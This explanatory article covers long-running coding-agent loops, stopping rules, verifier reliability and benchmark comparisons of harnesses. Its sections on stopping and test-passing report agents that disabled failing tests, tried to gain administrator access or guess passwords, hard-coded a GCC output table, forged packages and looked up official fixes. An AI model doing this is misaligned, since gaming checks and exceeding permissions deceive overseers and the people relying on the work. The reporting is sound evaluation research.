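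In terms of the formula, 16 loops were changing the same *F*, so while one agent worked, others could change the project. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could usually resolve them.

These are the project's totals, with averages based on 2,000 sessions:

| | Total | Per session |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2 billion | 1 million |
| Output tokens | 140 million | 70,000 |
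| Cost | Just under $20,000 | $10 |
| Lines in the finished compiler | 100,000 | 50 |

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback the agents received. Every session began with no memory of the project, so he had the agents maintain detailed README and progress files. The test program printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a log, to avoid filling the context. Because Claude would otherwise spend hours running tests, he added a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered more of the tests.

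Parallel work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. The agents could no longer divide the work this way when they reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. To get around this, Carlini had his test program compile a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established C compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in one of the randomly selected files, and the agents could narrow it down. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files.

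The finished compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, as well as programs such as SQLite, FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The new compiler can't replace GCC. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower code than GCC with none. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode and limits the code for that stage to 32 KB. The new compiler's version came to more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for this part.

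More iterations didn't remove these limits. Carlini tried hard to fix several of them, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked, even though he had already added automatic checks to stop agents from committing such changes. He concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. On the same project, Opus 4.5 had been the first model to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program. Anthropic has released several stronger models since the experiment. Carlini doesn't report a run with one agent or one long session for comparison, so his results don't show how much the restarts or the 16 parallel agents contributed.

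Some projects can't be divided up like this. Mishra-Sharma's program calculates a long chain of quantities, and a small error near the beginning shifts everything after it. He therefore had a single agent work through the problem in order, using subagents where needed. Over a few days, the program's results came within 1% of those from an established program, but it wasn't accurate enough in every case for serious use. For a while the agent tested only one set of input values, so it missed some bugs.

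### Scheduled and goal-driven loops

Huntley's command starts a new run as soon as the last one ends, while a scheduled loop starts runs at set times. By January 2026, Dex was running his code clean-up prompts once a night using cron, the standard Unix scheduler. He found one small change each morning more useful than 50 at once, because his team could review and merge it before the rest of the code changed. Each run also started from the current version of the project, which avoided the conflicts that had made his six-hour attempt fail.

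Scheduling suits ongoing work, such as keeping code in line with a set of standards. It needs little infrastructure. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, estimates that a programmer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file. In his view, Google's and Anthropic's products mostly add failure recovery, security and a way to see what the agents are doing.

A goal-driven loop continues until some condition is met. Anthropic released a plugin of this kind for Claude Code in December 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum. When the model tries to finish, the plugin makes it continue. Mishra-Sharma recommends the plugin for what he calls agentic laziness, where a model finds an excuse to stop partway through a long task, in one case that it was getting late.

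Despite its name, the plugin isn't an outer loop in the sense of the formula, because the same session continues with its history. Dex objects to it for this reason. He thinks the point of Ralph is to divide the work into small pieces with separate contexts, and that running forever is incidental. Unlike Huntley's one-line command, the plugin has a way to stop. In Mishra-Sharma's example, the goal is an accuracy of 0.1%, and the loop ends after 20 rounds or when the model outputs "DONE".

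## How a loop decides that the work is done

Huntley's one-line loop runs until somebody interrupts it. Most other loops have at least one stopping rule. Each rule can fail by ending the run while the work is unfinished or wrong, or by letting the agent continue when further steps no longer help.

| Stopping rule | Who applies it | Stops too early if | Runs on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply contains no tool call | The model decides, the harness notices | The model gives up or overlooks unfinished work | The model keeps checking finished work |
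| The model outputs a completion phrase | The model decides, the harness looks for the phrase | The model outputs it wrongly | The model finishes but leaves it out |
| The tests pass | The harness | The tests miss a fault | A test is wrong or can't run |
| An evaluator approves | A separate model run | The evaluator is lenient | The evaluator keeps finding trivial faults |
| The run reaches a step, time or cost limit | The harness | The task needs more steps | The agent finished or got stuck long before |
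| The model repeats the same call | The harness | The repetition was sensible, such as checking on a slow job | The model varies a failing call slightly each time |

The first two rules rely on the model's own judgement. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that steps end this way in the most widely used agent frameworks. A completion phrase prevents a model from accidentally ending the run when it pauses to report progress, but it doesn't make the claim of completion more reliable. Some harnesses use a tool call instead of a phrase. In an experiment in *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent finished by calling `task_complete` and could set a field in the call to mark the work as unverified.

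Fan and colleagues' harness ends a run when the model stops calling tools, or after 300 steps at most. After five identical calls in a row, it adds a reminder to try something else, and it is set to stop the run after eight identical calls that all fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar check for outer loops, which stops the loop if the files are the same after three iterations and hands the task to a person or a supervising program.

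A run that reaches a limit may still have produced good work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks, and its code passed on 65 of them.

### Stopping early and running on

Weak models tend to stop early. When Fan and colleagues removed the planning tool from their harness, the smallest Nemotron model stopped without editing a file in 68.6% of its SWE-bench Verified runs. The median run lasted five steps. The harness ended these runs because the model had stopped calling tools.

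Stronger models more often continue after they have solved the task. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. This showed when the code first became correct, which the agent itself couldn't know. The medians for four models on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Model | First correct version | Further steps in solved runs | Share of the run |
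|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Step 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Step 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Step 9 | 6 | 36% |

About half or more of the further steps were checks such as running tests. Some checking is necessary because the agent can't use the hidden tests to judge its work. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, depending on the model and benchmark, a later edit broke the code and the agent never repaired it.

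Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, examined whether a harness could stop such runs sooner. Using about 6,000 recorded runs, they worked out what each agent would have submitted if a given rule had stopped it. Their main model was Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping the first time the agent's own tests passed saved roughly a quarter of the cost but lowered the pass rate by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a repeat experiment, waiting until the tests had passed twice on the same code saved 23% and lowered the pass rate by 1.0 point, though the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points.

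The agent's own tests are a weak signal, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where they passed. How much this matters depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues split the loss in pass rate into three factors:

loss = *r* · *u* · *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed the code again, and *δ* is the share of these changes that fix wrong code minus the share that break correct code. For the two-pass rule, *δ* was similar in SWE-agent (0.08) and mini-SWE-agent (0.07). But the agent would have changed its code again in 40% of the stopped runs in SWE-agent and only 10% in mini-SWE-agent, and the rule lowered the pass rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more code than they fixed, so the rule raised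 the pass rate by 0.9 points.

Asking the model whether to stop worked less well than the two-pass rule. When Qwen3.6-27B was asked after its tests first passed, its answer was to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although the code was already correct in most of the others. Using a separate run of the same model as a judge saved 14.0% of the cost, compared with 20.8% for the two-pass rule on the same runs.

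Failed runs are longer still. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the October 2026 revision of SWE-bench Pro. The median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run with the same model and harness, so these agents seldom failed by giving up. The difference doesn't show that long runs cause failure, because difficult tasks take longer and also fail more often. A useful stopping rule would have to detect when a run is unlikely to succeed, which is harder than detecting that tests have passed.

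Some agents keep working after they have seen evidence that they can't finish the task without outside help. Chen and colleagues took solvable bug fixes and added obstacles such as a read-only source folder. In the runs that needed outside help, 98.6% of the agents gathered enough evidence to know they needed it, yet about a third kept going until they reached the 80-step limit. One agent, using Gemini 3.5 Flash, had enough evidence by step 5. It then retried the edit, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test.

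Adding an `escalate_to_human` tool reduced the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe requests, such as attempts to guess a password, fell from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%. The tool also led to a few unnecessary requests for help, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it. Without the tool, an agent could already end a blocked run by calling `task_complete` and marking the work as unverified. Chen and colleagues suggest the tool helped by making clear to the model that not finishing was acceptable.

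### How repetition magnifies a weak check

A check that rarely accepts bad work can still be unreliable in a loop. Suppose a wrong solution passes by chance 5% of the time, and the loop retries until something passes. If every attempt is wrong and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one false pass in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of incorrect attempts and its errors are independent. In a series of incorrect attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. The check's error rate stays the same, but the loop keeps only the attempt that passes, so each additional incorrect attempt raises the chance that the loop accepts incorrect work.

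Usually some attempts are correct. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and *b* the probability that it is wrong and passes. If the loop continues until an attempt passes, the probability that the accepted work is wrong is *b*/(*a* + *b*). With a check that passes all correct work and 5% of wrong work, the results are:

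| Attempts that are correct | *a* | *b* | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.045 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0495 | 83% |

The same check is therefore fairly safe on an easy task but almost useless on a very hard one, and outer loops tend to be used for hard tasks.

In practice, attempts at the same task are not independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a check whose rate of false passes varies from task to task, because a model may tend to make the mistakes that the check misses. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the check accepts every wrong solution on 5% of tasks and none on the rest. Twenty attempts would then produce a false pass on only 5% of tasks, compared with 64% if the attempts were independent. But a second check of the same kind wouldn't help with those tasks, whereas two independent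 checks would reduce false passes on a single attempt from 5% to 0.25%.

Feedback can make the problem worse than the 64% figure suggests. A coding agent normally sees which tests failed and edits the code to make them pass, so its later attempts are no longer random with respect to the check.

The 5% in these examples is an assumption, and few developers know the real figure for their own checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured it for their collection of agent loops by deliberately damaging finished work and running the checks on it. They found 47 checks that could pass because the thing to be checked was missing, so an agent could satisfy such a check by deleting the file. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 damaged versions in the test set, but they accepted 23.3% of versions with new kinds of damage.

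### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also deliberately pass its tests without doing the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that covered features separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements.

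One task was to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, the compiler already on the machine, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the saved result. This compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The outer loop made this worse. It used AIDE, a search method that keeps several versions of a program and develops those with the highest scores. AIDE chose the lookup table over an earlier version from the same search because the table scored higher on the visible tests. The earlier version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

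Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. A loop that stopped when the visible tests passed would have accepted this database.

More iterations didn't reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three outer loops tested, including a simple one modelled on Huntley's. When the agents could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

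Better tests therefore help only some of the time, and a harness also has to protect them from the agent. *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) sorts a project's files into three groups: ordinary code, which the agent may change freely; files it may change only with a person's approval; and files that determine the score, which it may never change. The agent can add tests but can't weaken existing ones.

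Protecting the test files isn't always enough. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, some agents that couldn't download a software package forged one on their own machine, and their code passed the tests there. Dan and colleagues caught this by applying only the agents' code changes to a clean copy of the project and rerunning the tests.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

It is hard to write tests for whether an application is pleasant to use or a design looks good. For such work, a loop can use an evaluator, a separate model run that judges the result. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Prithvi Rajasekaran, Anthropic Labs, March 2026) describes a harness that Rajasekaran built this way. He used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to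 make an agent critical of what it had just produced.

The harness has three agents:

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It describes what the product should do but leaves out most technical details, because a mistake there could affect everything built later.
2. The generator builds the application in stages called sprints, with one feature in each.
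3. The evaluator operates the running application through a browser, tests it and grades the sprint.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". The contract defines "done" before the generator writes any code. The evaluator then grades the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

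Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. Each had to build a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Playing the game | Characters didn't respond to the controls | Playable, with some faults |

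The full harness cost over 20 times as much. Its planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. One required a tool that filled a rectangle with tiles when the user dragged the mouse. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag, and reported that the fill function existed but didn't run properly. The finished game still had faults, including a wall too high to jump over.

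In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and revised its prompt. After several rounds of this, its grades were reasonable, but it still missed bugs in less prominent features. An evaluator is therefore another check with an unknown rate of false passes.

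Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while this work was under way, and Rajasekaran tried to simplify the harness. The first attempt cut too much at once and couldn't match the original results, so Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time. The new model could work coherently without sprints, so the harness stopped using them, and the evaluator examined the application only after the generator finished a complete build. The planner stayed because the generator built fewer features without it.

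The test of the simpler harness was a request for a music production program that runs in a browser. It took just under four hours and cost about $124:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
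| Third evaluation | 10 min | $4.06 |

The three evaluations made up only 8% of the cost. The first found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, although the specification required it. The second found that the record button changed state but didn't capture sound. The final program could produce a short song, but it was far from professional quality, and the evaluator couldn't hear the music.

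Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. The evaluator's findings make this plausible, but each comparison was a single demonstration judged by the person who had built the harness. In the game-maker experiment, the full harness also had a much longer specification and spent 22 times as much, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. A fairer test would give a single agent the same specification and a $200 budget. The music program had no comparison run with the original harness.

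## What changes when the harness is swapped and the model is kept

Published comparisons sometimes find large differences between harnesses that call the same model. Liu and Han cite a spread of 23.8 percentage points among six harnesses in Harness-Bench and 27.4 points among five harnesses in Claw-SWE-Bench with one fixed model. Both benchmarks have since appeared in revised versions with seven harnesses each, and the new data help explain gaps of this size.

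### Where the largest gaps come from

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models on 274 office and programming tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The gap was 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

A missing tool accounts for part of that gap. In 261 runs of Qwen in Goose, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, and 68 of them were attempts to read a file with `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a `read` tool, but in Goose the model has to read text files through the shell, which the other models did. These calls affected only 33 tasks, so something else must have gone wrong too. On some tasks, Qwen reached the right decisions in Goose but never wrote the plan to carry them out.

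Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran every combination of seven harnesses and three models three times on 350 GitHub issues. The gap between the best and worst harness was largest with Qwen 3.6-flash, at 24.3 points. That model solved 62.8% of the issues in Hermes Agent and 38.5% in GenericAgent. Hermes Agent also came first and GenericAgent last with the other two models, 10.2 points apart each time. Chance is unlikely to explain a pattern this consistent. But GenericAgent is designed to save tokens, and it was the cheapest harness with all three models. Without GenericAgent and a variant derived from it, the gaps are 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points.

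A harness also needs an adapter, the code that gives it the benchmark's tasks and collects its work. In the original Claw-SWE-Bench results, the harness OpenClaw scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. The revised scores, both with the model GLM 5.1, are 19.3% and 71.2%. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its changes as a patch, a text format in which one wrong line number can make the whole patch unusable. The benchmark couldn't apply 69.1% of these patches, but about 62% of the rest solved the issue. With the complete adapter, the model edited the files and git produced the patch. Most of the 52-point difference between the revised scores therefore comes from the output format rather than from how well the agent fixes bugs.

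### Reruns as a control

Even with a good adapter, an agent's results vary between runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten reruns of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most harness comparisons run each combination only once, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from this variation.

Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had estimated would take at least an hour. They also repeated runs without changing anything. The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results.

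The table gives the number of tasks passed out of 45, with one number for each run:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
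| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |

Each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses differed by at most 1.5 points, which is well within chance. Reruns matter because the gap between harnesses can change from one run to the next. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three harnesses passed 24 tasks in the second.

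Liu and Han also counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to another. At the median, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes, a harness swap also changed 13%, and a model swap changed 26%. Pass rates move less because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If three tasks go from fail to pass and three others go from pass to fail, 13% of the 45 outcomes have changed but the pass rate is the same.

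A harness could still be reliably better at certain tasks even if its total is no higher. To test this, Liu and Han looked at the two Qwen models and found 12 cases in which two harnesses had different results on a task in both runs. The same harness did better both times in five cases, and the better harness changed in seven, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model did better both times in 10 of 15 cases.

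### How much 45 tasks can show

Two runs on the 45 tasks typically disagree on about six. Only those six help to show which harness is better, because the other 39 have the same outcome in both. If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the probability that all six favour the same harness is

*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 2/64 ≈ 0.03

The factor of 2 is there because either harness could be the winner. For a result of five against one, the calculation includes the six possible positions of the odd task as well as the more extreme six-nil result:

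*p* = 2 × (6 + 1)/64 = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05. Winning six tasks to none, a lead of 13 points, just meets that threshold, while winning five to one, a lead of 9 points, falls well short. If the harnesses disagree on only five tasks, no result can be significant, because even five to none gives a *p* of 0.06. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

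For more precision, they ran four of the models on the rest of SWE-bench Verified, which gave them 445 tasks they could score. That is enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. The table gives the pass rates, averaged over two runs for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from the first run for the other models:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
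| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% |

Claude Code sends the most text with each call and mini-SWE-agent the least, yet their scores differed by only 0.2 points on average across the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code did slightly better than mini-SWE-agent with Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own model. It passed 11 tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed and failed three that mini-SWE-agent passed, which gives *p* = 0.057, or 0.17 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

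Even with 445 tasks, a single run can give a misleading comparison of harnesses. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Pairings that do differ

Some combinations of model and harness performed unusually well or badly. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the 445 tasks. The likely cause is OpenCode's 32,000-token limit on each reply, which sometimes cut the model off mid-reasoning. Claude Code also has a limit, but it prompts the model to continue after reaching it. OpenCode doesn't, and 34 of its runs ended when the reply was cut off; 33 of those runs failed.

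Two follow-up experiments support this explanation only weakly. On the affected tasks, a limit of 131,000 tokens raised OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (*p* = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised the average pass rate on a similar set of tasks from 58.5% to 63.4% (*p* = 0.29). Many of these tasks weren't cut off again when Liu and Han reran them, so there were fewer cutoffs to fix.

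With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was ahead instead. It passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, 14 points more than mini-SWE-agent on average, but led by less than two points on the 445 other tasks. The 14-point lead was the largest of the 21 differences in that part of the experiment, and the largest of many estimates tends to be partly luck. A programmer who tested only one of these two models could have concluded that OpenCode is much worse or much better than its rivals, depending on the model.

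Other pairings of model and harness may differ more than those Liu and Han tested. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in those two harnesses and two others. Liu and Han didn't test Codex, so their results don't rule out a large loss when a Claude model runs in OpenAI's harness.

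Choosing a harness separately for each model brings only a small benefit on average. Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and then tested the choices on others. Compared with using a single harness for all ten models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Six of the seven harnesses came first with at least one model, but Nanobot came last with six of the ten, so a poor harness may be easier to identify than the best one.

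### Models and harnesses on other benchmarks

Dan and colleagues found small differences between harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2. They tested three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another coding harness, with one attempt at each of the 642 tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
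| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other harnesses. Among the other comparisons, only the 1.7-point difference between Pi and OpenCode with Kimi K3 was statistically significant.

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and harness for another 0.4%. The harness looks less important by this measure than by pass rates, because a share of variance grows with the square of a gap. Pass rates span 8.5 points across models, averaged over the harnesses, and 3 points across harnesses, averaged over the models. The model gap is about three times as large, so its share of the variance is roughly nine times as large.

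The remaining 65% of the variation includes chance and any tendency of a harness to suit particular tasks. One attempt per combination can't separate the two, but Liu and Han's reruns suggest that chance is the larger part. The shares depend on which models and harnesses are compared. Including a much weaker model would have raised the share due to the model.

Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark, gives a similar ratio. Liu and Han report that scores on it spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across 12 models with the harness fixed. Most of these results come from single runs, so chance could account for much of the 4.9-point spread.

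METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when an agent succeeds at it in about half of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions at each step, uses other model calls to rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one.

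To estimate the effect of chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

METR's agents worked alone, whereas Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by programmers who check in and reply. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. The two products may therefore be more useful in ordinary work than this test suggests.

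### What the harness does to the cost

Changing the harness can affect cost far more than the pass rate. The table gives Liu and Han's average cost per attempt, in yuan for the Chinese models and dollars for Claude. Two of the models have a separate row for a rerun.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hard tasks | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
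| GLM-5.3-Flash, rerun | ¥2.09 | ¥1.06 | ¥0.52 | 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hard tasks | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| HY4-Preview, rerun | ¥2.42 | ¥3.20 | ¥1.63 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard tasks | ¥0.31 | ¥0.35 | ¥0.41 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 445 tasks | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard tasks | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

Each harness cost the most with at least one model. The large cost differences recurred in the rerun, but many of the differences in pass rate did not. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 steps per task at about 75,000 input tokens per step, or 6.6 million tokens per task, while OpenCode took 55 steps at 35,000, or 1.9 million. Over two runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Each solved task cost ¥4.28 in Claude Code and ¥1.36 in OpenCode.

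Different releases of one harness can also differ in cost. With Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks at $0.73 per task, while a current release passed 35 or 36 at about $1.65 per task. The old release doesn't turn on extended reasoning by default.

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

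Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points. The paper also reports that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, for example 1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, but this gap is probably a measurement error.

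Goose's figure is implausibly low, at about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of the 18 turns. Even mini-SWE-agent's very short preamble is longer than that, and a harness also has to send the growing history. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out most of the input. In Harness-Bench, the gap between Goose and OpenCode was much smaller, with Goose using 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000.

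With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code was the most expensive of Liu and Han's three harnesses but the cheapest of the seven in Harness-Bench, at $0.009 per task compared with $0.053 for OpenCode. Harness-Bench's tasks were shorter, but Claude Code's input and output together came to only about 7,700 tokens per request, less than half of the preamble alone in Liu and Han's experiment. The two studies must therefore have configured Claude Code or counted its tokens differently. Cost comparisons need a check that each harness's token count includes all tokens, including those read from the cache.

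### The exception of ProgramBench

*Beyond the Model* found a clear advantage for product harnesses on ProgramBench. The scores appear to be the average percentage of tests that the agent's program passes, over 200 tasks:

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

The product harnesses led mini-SWE-agent by 7.3 to 9.5 points, although they were within a point of each other.

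On 300 bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro, the same study found that the gap between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent nearly closed for the strongest models. OpenCode led by 6.0 points with the older Qwen3-Max but by only 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro the scores were 34.3% and 33.7%, a difference of about two tasks. On ProgramBench the pattern was reversed, and only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode.

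Noise probably can't explain the ProgramBench gap, even though the study reports only one score for each combination. If swapping the harness typically changed the score on a single task by 25 points in either direction, the average over 200 tasks would vary by only about 1.8 points (25 divided by the square root of 200). A faulty adapter is also an unlikely cause, because it would have to harm mini-SWE-agent, which needs little more than a shell, and spare the two more complicated harnesses.

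Limits on the runs deserve more suspicion, because they can create a gap between harnesses that otherwise score about the same. Liu and Han took the first runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which all three harnesses had passed about 83% of the tasks. They recalculated the results as if every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens had failed. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. The drop was largest for mini-SWE-agent because its runs produced the most output.

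On ProgramBench, the researchers lowered the limit from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. Runs in mini-SWE-agent averaged fewer than 150 steps, so most probably ended well before the limit, though some of the longest may have hit it.

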